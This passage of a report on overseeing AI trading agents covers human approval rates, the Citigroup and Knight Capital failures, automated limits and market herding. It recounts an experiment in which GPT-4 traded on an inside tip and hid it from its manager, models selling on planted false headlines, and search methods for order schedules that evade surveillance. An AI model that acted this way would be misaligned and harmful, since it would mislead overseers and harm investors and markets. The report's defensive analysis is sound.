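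Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide, ranging from 11 minutes to more than three days over a weekend. That is fast enough for a strategy change proposed overnight, but far too slow for most orders.

For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval. The agent made 56 changes, 24 of them on a second account that mirrors Zhang's real holdings and can't send orders. The code rejected none. The changes added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies in one night, so Zhang made at most eight separate judgments. Zhang points out that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, since an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons.

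Zhang therefore kept reviewing the agent's work, but about a week later. With real money, a faulty rule could have traded throughout that week.

The study contains much less evidence about orders. Only 12 stock orders went through the approval queue, and Zhang rejected one. Even if those 12 were a random sample, the long-run rejection rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. The rejection rate also can't stand in for the catch rate, c, because calculating c requires knowing how many of the 12 orders were bad, including any that Zhang approved.

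Zhang, the operator, also helped write the study and had no money at risk. Real losses might make a reviewer more careful, or anxious enough to refuse good trades. The period with approval also came first, so differences in the market may explain some of what changed. Zhang therefore doesn't claim that either arrangement is safer.

Some of the worst problems never produced an approval request. For several days all four live strategies had the status of drafts, so the software wasn't watching their stop-losses, although every screen displayed them normally. Another time, the broker's reply contained no order number, but the software recorded the orders as submitted, so five rules that could fire only once were used up on trades that never existed. Zhang found both problems by hand. Approving each trade can help a customer catch a bad order, but it doesn't show them that a sale they were counting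 on will never be proposed.

### Citigroup's trade of May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader made an error and then approved it several times. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. At $7,684.40 per unit, this created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks.

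The trader checked the value, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority adds that 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The soft block on the total value should have been the most useful warning, but it showed only a message that the total was unavailable for lack of market data. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and chose to override them.

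The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box showing that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, almost 3,400 times what the trader had intended to sell.

Other controls stopped or suspended most of the remaining orders, and an algorithm designed to spread the sales over the day slowed the rest. The trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes after sending them, but $1.4 billion of shares had already been sold. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, says this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

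An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the sales coincided with the fall, but does not claim they caused all of it. The episode became known as the Nordic flash crash. Deloitte describes ESMA's 2024 review of pre-trade controls as a follow-up to it.

This error shows that adding warnings can make a review worse. A reviewer is more likely to notice a warning about a $196 billion sale if it appears alone than if they have just dismissed 711 warnings. The error doesn't show how often an independent reviewer would fail, because it is a single case and the trader was reviewing their own order.

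The trader eventually found the error in a separate risk system, which showed a fast-growing $800 million position that would gain if shares fell. The trader had expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if they rose. Two teams that were supposed to monitor trading didn't warn the trader. One was covering for absent colleagues and failed to escalate 284 alerts. The other, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

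In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that the employee handling the payment and the official assigned to check it both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment.

In both cases the approvers missed an enormous error, which someone later found by looking at different figures. The cases can't show how often approvers fail, because newspapers have no reason to report an order that a reviewer corrected.

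### How often people refuse an AI agent's bad requests

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the research and reports that people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Approval requests normally show the agent's answer first.

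Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the firm replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

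Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own money. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Two smaller experiments found higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let 40.3% of these through. About a third of them accepted $12 of travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody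 had requested. Some may have wanted these extras, so the approvals may not all have been oversights.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent that handled emails, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Participants refused 45% of these when they saw a plain approval request, and about 76% when the screen also showed the original instruction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action.

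| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests shown to each | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain request | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

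Reviewers caught the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest. The tasks and reviewers also differed, so rarity may not fully explain the result. But a customer whose agent gets one order in 100 wrong is in a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers than to that of people who see a bad request half the time.

In the earlier example of a $2,000 order, approval was worth $2 if the customer caught half of the bad orders. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it is worth 54 cents. At 5%, it is worth 20 cents. The 20 seconds of the customer's time cost about 17 cents, which leaves only about 3 cents to cover any cost of delay.

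Even these figures may overstate the benefit of human review, because automatic checks would have stopped some of the orders that people catch. Anthropic's automated check, which is an AI model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It missed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Trading limits work differently from that check, but there too the benefit of human approval comes from the bad orders that only a person would stop.

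### Why fewer requests can stop more errors

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that sending every action to that person can be less safe than sending only some. This is a result from a model, not a study of people, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Let s be the share of bad orders that software correctly picks out for review. Selective review then stops more bad orders than universal review if

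**s × c(few) > c(all)**

where c(few) is the catch rate when the reviewer sees few requests and c(all) is the rate when they see every order. If c(few) is 50% and c(all) is 13.6%, the software needs to pick out only a little over a quarter of the bad orders. An agent that places 100 orders a day might send its customer only those above $1,000, those in a stock the account has never held, and those in securities that are hard to resell.

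People also turn off approval prompts if there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do.

Rules written in advance reduce approval requests only if people are willing to choose something other than "ask". Yan let another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group stopped fewer unrequested actions than the people who were asked to approve every action, yet felt no less in control. A customer's sense of control is therefore a poor guide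 to whether a safeguard works.

Asking people to approve plans may be a better way to cut the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Zhang rejected two of six proposed changes of strategy but only one of 12 orders, though those numbers are tiny. People may reject a plan because they want something different and not because it contains an error, but they evidently read plans before deciding.

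### What the approval screen should show

An approval screen has to show the current price. In the example data for AllPath's approval screen, a rule to buy $2,000 of AMD shares below $155 triggers at $154.62. By the time the operator looks, the price is $164.15, and the screen shows both this price and the 6.2% rise since the trigger. Without the new price, the operator might approve a purchase that no longer meets the rule.

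AllPath's agent recorded that approvals for some volatile stocks took roughly 20 to 120 minutes. One sale meant to happen above $1,050 went through at $1,038, more than 1% lower. The agent chose its examples to illustrate the problem, and other delays may have improved the price. To prevent this, an approval could expire after a few minutes or if the price moves by more than a set amount.

The screen should also show the order's value in money, next to the customer's original instruction and the share of the account that the order would use. "Buy 1,000 shares" doesn't look alarming to someone who doesn't remember the share price, while "$100,000" probably does. The comparisons are needed because an amount alone can fail to stop an error. Citigroup's final confirmation box showed the total in dollars, and the trader still approved the order. With the comparisons, a customer who asked for 10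 shares would see that the order is for 1,000 and would use all the cash in the account.

If the software can't calculate the amount, it should show an error and stop. Citigroup's screen instead displayed −58,000,000, which looked right because it repeated the trader's mistaken entry.

The order's combined effect with earlier orders matters too. A twelfth $100 purchase of Acme looks harmless alone, but the customer may object if they see that Acme would then make up 60% of the account. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, showing the exact details of an action raised the refusal rate for bad requests from 45% to about 57%, and adding the original instruction and a full history raised it to 67.5%. Organising the same facts around their combined effect raised it to almost 76%, but that increase could be due to chance.

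With the fullest screen, participants also took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and refused more legitimate requests (14% instead of 8%). This is another reason to reserve fuller screens for a few orders.

The information shown to approvers should come from the broker's systems, not from the agent's description of its order. If a malicious web page has manipulated the agent, that description may be part of the attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

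A refusal should apply to the purpose of the order as well as its details. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. Similarly, if a customer refuses an order for 400 shares of a company, a trading agent might next propose 100. The approval screen could let the customer refuse only that order or rule out the company entirely.

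### A reviewer who knows something else

Even a very good screen can't help a reviewer who has no basis for disagreeing with the agent. The customer with the house deposit knows when they need the money, Zhang had a view about semiconductors, and the third Citigroup employee had the account balances. A reviewer who knows only what the agent has told them can check little more than whether the request is internally consistent.

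This limits the value of adding a second approver. If two people each catch 13.6% of bad orders independently, together they catch about 25%, but the second may add nothing if both rely on the same misleading figure. A firm gains more from a second approver who works from different records. For example, one approver could check the order against the instruction while the other compares it with the fund's total holdings.

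Software can ask reviewers what amount they expect before showing them the agent's answer, then compare the two itself, so that no one has to notice the difference later. Citigroup's software could have asked the trader for the total value they intended to sell and compared the reply, $58 million, with the $196 billion awaiting confirmation. A broker could ask retail customers for a maximum amount when they give the instruction.

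A reviewer's independent knowledge may also fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they must step in. Much of the evidence they collect comes from other fields, and they wrote their paper to argue for better oversight. But the concern applies to a customer who has let an agent do all the research for a year. They still know when they need the money, but may no longer be able to judge whether a biotechnology company is worth buying.

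### An experiment with planted orders

A broker could measure c by testing its own customers with planted errors, as in the third step of the pilot described earlier. Customers would agree in advance without knowing when the test would come, and the broker would tell each of them about it as soon as they had decided whether to approve.

The planted orders should resemble real mistakes, such as ten times the intended number of shares, a company with a similar name, a duplicate, or a purchase that no longer makes sense at the current price. At least one kind should follow the customer's instruction but still be wrong for the customer, like the biotechnology shares bought with a house deposit. The broker should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind, because customers may spot most wrong quantities but almost no duplicates. It should not plant orders that its automatic limits would block.

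Planted orders also have to be rare, or customers will start looking for them. If each customer sees only one among about 100 genuine orders, the broker would need about 330 customers per screen to distinguish a 25% catch rate from a 35% one, by the usual statistical standards. Testing two screens on six kinds of mistake would take about 4,000 customers, less than 3% of those who had opened accounts for agents at Robinhood by September. Each customer in the test would have to place about 100 orders within a reasonable time.

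The experiment should include customers who don't approve orders but are notified after each trade. The broker could notify them of a planted trade that never took place, time how long they take to object, and use market prices over that period to calculate how much the mistake would have cost them. If most customers objected within minutes, approval would add little for shares that are easy to resell. If most never noticed, approval could be worthwhile even if it caught a fairly small share of errors.

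The broker would also need to record how many genuine orders customers refused and how prices moved while they decided. Customers who know they might be tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate would be closer to an upper limit than to an average.

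## Can automated limits contain an AI agent?

Automated limits don't become less reliable after 50 requests, as a tired human approver might, but they can be missing, disconnected or applied to the wrong thing. All three failures occurred at Knight Capital, the US broker whose software sent a large number of unintended orders on 1 August 2012. Knight's software was rule-based and used no AI, but an AI agent's orders reach the market through similar systems, and the agent depends on the same kinds of limits.

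### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent these to trading venues. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the failure to an update of this router. Knight meant the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

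From 27 July, Knight installed the update in stages. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. This function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending child orders after their parent orders were complete.

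The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,480 a second and almost 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, slightly above the $440 million first reported.

A cap on order size wouldn't have helped, because the average execution was for only about 100 shares. Other safeguards could have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it.

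| Safeguard | What Knight had | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Second check of the installation | No written requirement | Found the missed server before trading began |
| Fault alerts | 97 automatic e-mails before the market opened, which staff generally didn't read | Given staff up to 89 minutes to fix the fault |
| Comparison of child orders with the parent order | None in the router | Stopped each order once it was complete |
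| Position limit | $2 million for the account that collected the unexplained trades, with no link to order entry | Stopped the trading within seconds |
| Shutdown procedure | No clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Shortened the 45 minutes |

The position limit alone, enforced as a hard block at $2 million, would have stopped Knight's router after about one second, because the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost around $140,000.

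Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

Knight couldn't have had people approve every child order, because at ten seconds per order it would have needed almost 15,000 reviewers working at once. A reviewer could have checked the 212 parent orders, but would have been right to approve them all, because the customers wanted those trades and the fault came later. A human check of the installation could have prevented the loss. EU law also requires approval at this stage, with a designated person authorising an algorithm before it goes live.

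Ten months earlier, another Knight system had traded on test data and lost almost $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't examine more broadly whether the company could stop erroneous orders from any source.

Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to a censure, an independent review and a $12 million penalty, which was less than 3% of what the fault had cost. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

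### Limits that block nothing

Many published designs for AI trading agents lack limits that can stop an order. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs and found that none of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration.

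Seven of the 15 teams released working code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes into its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code includes neither. Two releases also run code written by the model on the operator's computer without isolating it, so a malicious news item that reaches the model could do much more damage than a bad trade.

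These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order to a broker. The missing limits would matter once somebody connected one to a real account. The broker's own checks would still apply, but they might let the agent lose everything in the account. The audit of the code relied heavily on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, although its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings and a separate automatic search confirmed that no release contained code for sending orders.

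Some of the evidence about agents in operation comes from companies that sell them. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports on four agents run by Hygentra, which offers investors an agent-trading platform and licenses its technology to brokers. All four authors work for Hygentra, so they have a commercial interest in showing that its agents obey limits. Their data cover 2,627 trades between February and August 2026, mostly in crypto derivatives. About 82% of the trades were simulated.

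In Hygentra's system, the model chooses the asset, the direction, a stop-loss and a profit target, and separate software carries out the trade. Measured by size, 97.5% of the losses fell within the stop-losses set when the trades opened. The agents also didn't widen their stop-losses after losing. One agent lost money overall because it had too many small losses, and it would have done so even if every stop-loss had worked perfectly.

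The agents were supposed to hold at most five positions at a time, but one held more than five for 28 days and reached seven. A hard block would have prevented the sixth. Then, from 13 to 25 August, a setting stopped stop-losses and profit targets from executing during a technical migration. People, not the agents, had configured it that way, by mistake or by choice, and Hygentra was placing real orders at the time.

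One agent made its entire profit over the six months on trades that closed outside its own exit rules, most of them during the outage. Someone watching only its returns would have had no reason to suspect that the stop-losses were off.

A firm should therefore test its limits directly. Before trading each day and after every software change, it could use a test security to send an order that the limits should reject. If the order goes through, the firm doesn't start the agent. Counting rejections can't replace this test. The code checks in AllPath rejected none of the agent's 56 strategy changes, which might mean the changes were sound or the checks were too loose.

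### Why a check on each order misses a pattern

Even a limit that works can miss manipulation spread over several orders. Suppose traders normally offer to buy 10 lots of Acme at the best price, and a limit rejects any single order for more than 20. An agent might try spoofing by placing buy orders to raise the price, then cancelling them once it has sold. The limit would block one order for 60 lots but allow six orders for 10 lots each.

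Software can recognise the pattern only if it has data on the agent's other open orders, its sale on the opposite side and the later cancellations. A gate can track open orders and completed trades, but it checks each new order before the agent has cancelled it. It can cap the total, but detecting the full sequence requires surveillance afterwards.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of control in a simulated market. In 1,680 twelve-minute sessions, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the state of the market once a minute and replied with orders. The models had legitimate tasks, either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Some sessions had only a basic position limit. In others, a gate checked each order, and in some of these it also capped the total quantity waiting on each side of the market.

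Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. Both triggered alerts as market makers, but every alert was for a self-match, in which the agent bought from itself. Self-matches can mislead other traders because they look like real activity. These seem to have been accidents, in which a new order crossed an old one the model had left in the market. Without a gate or any reminder about conduct, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. Haiku did so in only 3 of 240, with or without a reminder.

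A gate that rejected such orders eliminated the alerts, but it also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, which count how much it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Most of this reduction probably came from a separate rule against quoting at more than two prices on one side, which 63 of the 89 rejected orders broke. Only 16 would have been self-matches. A firm worried mainly about accidental self-trades could first try the self-match check alone.

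Adding one sentence about proper conduct to the instructions also helped Sonnet, which then traded with itself in 2 of 30 sessions run without a gate. The same reminder reduced Haiku's fills without any detectable benefit. An instruction can make a fault less frequent, but it doesn't block the action as a limit would.

### What zero alerts can mean

The alerts disappeared because the gate made them impossible, so the zero doesn't show that the models had learned to avoid self-trades. The same can happen with caps on total size. Let d be the normal quantity at the best price. The gate lets an agent have at most m × d waiting on one side, and surveillance raises an alert at k × d. Once the gate has accepted the agent's last order, the total can only fall, as orders fill or the agent cancels them. If d stays constant, surveillance can never raise this alert when

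**m < k**

In TradeGauntlet, m was 2 and k was 3. A supervisor who saw no alerts would have learned something about the gate but nothing about the agent's conduct or the quality of the surveillance.

Nandi and colleagues used a conventional search program, with no language model, to look for weaknesses that the models hadn't exposed. The program looked for schedules of split orders that would profit from the price reaction without triggering an alert. It tried different sizes, prices and timings, with separate searches for each combination of gate and market behaviour. None of the 24 schedules it selected triggered a conduct alert in 2,400 new sessions. In one comparison, a simple scripted version of the tactic triggered an alert in every session, while the program's schedule triggered none and kept about 81% of the gain from moving the price.

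Despite that gain from moving the price, the schedules lost money overall in nearly all the market conditions tested because they paid the gap between buying and selling prices. Schedules found in the calmer artificial market were also less stealthy when the simulator used recorded prices of two Nasdaq stocks from 2012, triggering alerts in more than half of the tests without a gate. After a new search on the recorded prices, alerts fell to between 3 and 4 in 30.

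A statistical detector that examined whole sessions caught all 2,400 searched sessions. But it was trained on schedules of the same family and might miss a different tactic. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 such market-making sessions are really manipulative. Even if the detector catches all 10, it will raise about 150 false alerts, and only about 6% of its alerts will be genuine. That rate may be acceptable if staff have time to investigate the alerts, but such an alert would be a poor reason to shut down an agent automatically.

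Tighter caps also restrict legitimate trading. In a rough comparison, a cap at twice the normal quantity reduced the best gains found by about 40%. Halving that cap reduced them further but kept large legitimate market makers almost entirely out of the market.

All of these figures come from an artificial market with one security and one account under test, and the independent researchers who produced them also wrote the detection rules. The figures don't measure how often real agents manipulate prices, but they do show that the number of alerts is a bad measure of an agent's honesty.

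### Orders that are wrong because of the reason

Some bad trades don't form a pattern either. Wang and Saxena gave three models a 300-share position, a 600-share limit, recent prices and, in half the cases, an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. The headline was false, but the limit would have allowed every sale because selling reduces the position.

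The models also received news based on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold their whole position every time they read a fake press release modelled on one that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes in 2000. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Given that tweet, DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases, while Luna almost always held its shares, usually to wait for confirmation.

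Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet mentioned Barack Obama, and it often identified the hoax. It sold in 96% of cases when the tweet said "the President" instead. Gemini was evidently recalling the event rather than judging whether the claim was plausible, and recall wouldn't protect a customer from a new hoax.

A broker could require a second source before an agent trades on news. This would prevent some trades on false headlines, but it can delay a sale when the news is true, and two websites may copy the same false report. Checking only that a report comes from a known outlet wouldn't have caught the 2013 tweet, which came from the Associated Press's real account.

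An agent can also trade on accurate information that is illegal to use. In 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a fictional firm that was under pressure to improve its results. A colleague told the model about an unannounced merger and warned that management disapproved of insider trading. Nobody had told GPT-4 to break the rule or to lie, but it usually bought the shares anyway. When its manager asked about the trade, it usually hid the tip and gave another reason.

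GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its behaviour is a poor guide to current models. TradeGauntlet provides some newer evidence about a different offence. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet 5.5 to take over from the search program and design orders that would evade surveillance, it refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection. The test covered only one model and one wording of the request. A refusal also gives limited protection, because the conventional search program found order schedules that evaded surveillance without Sonnet's help.

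Sonnet's refusals don't show what it would do with an inside tip. The request in TradeGauntlet openly described a way to evade surveillance, whereas GPT-4, in the 2023 experiment, had an ordinary job in which breaking the rule would help. The models in TradeGauntlet also didn't have to explain their trades to a manager, so the test didn't show whether they would lie. Anyone who repeats the 2023 experiment should change the story as well as the names, because newer models may have been trained on accounts of it and could recognise it, as Gemini recognised the 2013 hoax.

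An order based on inside information may have a normal price and size, so ordinary limits won't stop it. Firms can keep a list of companies whose shares their staff may not trade, and block agents from trading them too. That works if compliance staff know about the merger. If the tip reaches only the agent, the firm has to restrict which messages the agent can read, compare its trades with later news, and keep complete records of its inputs. In GPT-4's case, the message from its colleague would have explained the trade, but the explanation it gave its manager would not have.

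### Proving that an order complies

If the rules are clear, software can check with mathematical certainty whether an action follows them. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes this for financial agents, using Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A compliance officer would write each rule in English, and an AI model called Aristotle would translate it into Lean before trading starts. Whenever an agent proposed an order, the software would generate a claim that the order satisfies every rule. The order would go through only if Lean accepted a proof of that claim.

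One of the proposal's sample rules forbids trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Let q be the number of shares, P the price and C the available capital. The claim is then

**q × P ≤ 0.10 × C**

With $1 million of capital, the limit is $100,000. An order for 2,000 shares at $49 is worth $98,000 and passes, but Lean blocks an order for 2,100 shares at that price, worth $102,900, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

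For a rule this simple, an ordinary program that compares two numbers would work just as well. A proof is more useful when a firm has hundreds of rules that interact, because it can show that an order satisfies all of them together. The design partly answers the objection in the *Agentic Trading* survey that translating policies with a language model introduces randomness into the controls, because the model translates each rule only once, people can inspect the result before it takes effect, and Lean applies it identically every time.

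But the proof is only about the rule as someone translated it. The formula above ignores orders that are already open. An agent could send ten orders worth $98,000 each, and Lean would correctly prove that every one complies, although together they would commit $980,000. Knight's position limits had the same gap, because they didn't count outstanding orders. The firm can close it by adding the value V of the day's earlier trades and open orders:

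**q × P + V ≤ 0.10 × C**

Lean can't detect that the firm needed the second formula instead of the first. Rashie calls the translation the system's main vulnerability, partly because an attacker might manipulate Aristotle into writing a valid rule with the wrong meaning.

The check also needs correct inputs. During a data failure, Citigroup's software used a price of −1 and calculated an order value of −58,000,000. That value is below any positive limit, so a prover given the same price would have accepted the order. The firm would need further rules requiring a positive, recent price.

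The proposal's claims about speed and law need some caution. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from software that Amazon Web Services uses to decide who may access its systems, not from a test on trading rules. Rashie also argues that the system would satisfy the Market Access Rule, and that a filter based on probabilities would violate the broker's duty to have exclusive control over its limits. But that duty concerns who controls the limits, not how certain the checks are. The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls. It also requires supervision, surveillance and regular reviews, which a proof about one order can't provide.

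Much of what a firm or customer cares about is never written as a formula. No inequality defines an honest reason for cancelling an order, or a suitable investment for someone with a house deposit. The customer could still turn part of what they know into a rule, such as keeping $20,000 in cash until the end of March, and ordinary software could then stop the agent from spending that money on biotechnology shares. But the customer has to think of the rule before the agent trades, and a prover can't detect that it's missing.

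## What happens when many agents trade alike?

Even if software confirms that each order follows a firm's rules and the customer confirms that it makes sense, a thousand such orders can crash a share price if they arrive together. Suppose 1,000 customers each own 300 Acme shares, and their agents all read a report that regulators are investigating the company. Selling 300 shares is a reasonable response, but if every agent does it within four minutes, 300,000 shares reach the market and the price may fall much further than the news justifies. Other agents then see the price falling, and some sell too. Each customer sees only their own order, and each broker sees only its own customers' orders.

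Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The Bank is running simulations to test for such herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Breeden also said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, so the concern is mostly about the future.

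### One false headline and 200 agents

Wang and Saxena, who found that language models sell on false news, also simulated hundreds of agents doing so at once. Their simulated market runs for an hour and trades one stock, priced at $100 a share. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes whether to trade, with the probabilities of buying and selling that the researchers had measured in real models. After ten minutes, almost all the agents receive a false headline about an investigation.

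The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 92% of runs with 200 agents, and in every run with 300. In one run with 400 agents, the price dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

The speed of the selling matters as much as the amount. In this market, investors who know the share's value buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If others steadily sell r shares a second, the price settles at a discount of D dollars, where

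**D = r/80**

A fund that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the formula predicts a discount of $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. The 400 agents together held the same number of shares but sold almost all of them within about four minutes, and the price fell by 9.6%. The formula predicts a discount of only about $6 at that speed. The rest of the fall probably comes from agents selling in blocks and from the simulation's assumption that sharp price moves make a market thinner.

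Falling prices can also trigger sales, even without a headline. When a large outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%, because they often sold once their positions were losing money. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna ignored price changes and didn't deepen the fall.

A big company's share price is much harder to move than the simulated one. Real agents also run on different schedules. When each agent's interval varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the price in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%.

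### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated selling in a real market triggered more automated selling. According to a joint report published that September by the SEC and the US futures regulator, at 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its algorithm to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

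High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and then began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few investors wanted to keep what it was selling. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and futures prices began to recover.

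Later accounts dispute how much blame the fund company deserves. CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the company's orders were a small part of the trading and that more than half of them went through while prices were rising. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the futures in line with funds that track the same index. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the official report hadn't mentioned, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. He pleaded guilty the next year, but Eric Aldrich and colleagues concluded in 2017 that his spoofing was unlikely to have caused the crash.

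Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of individual futures trades and found that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. If so, a supervisor checking each of those traders for unusual behaviour might have found nothing wrong, even as the market fell.

### Do language models herd more than people?

In one laboratory test, AI agents herded less than finance professionals, meaning they were less likely to ignore their own information and follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, used AI agents to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private clue that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades, and then chose to buy, sell or pass.

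Four language models used their clues rationally in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their clues in at most 9% of decisions, and the professionals in about 20%. When the models ignored their clues, they traded against the crowd. But after the researchers told them when following others would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in one version. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore lead them to herd.

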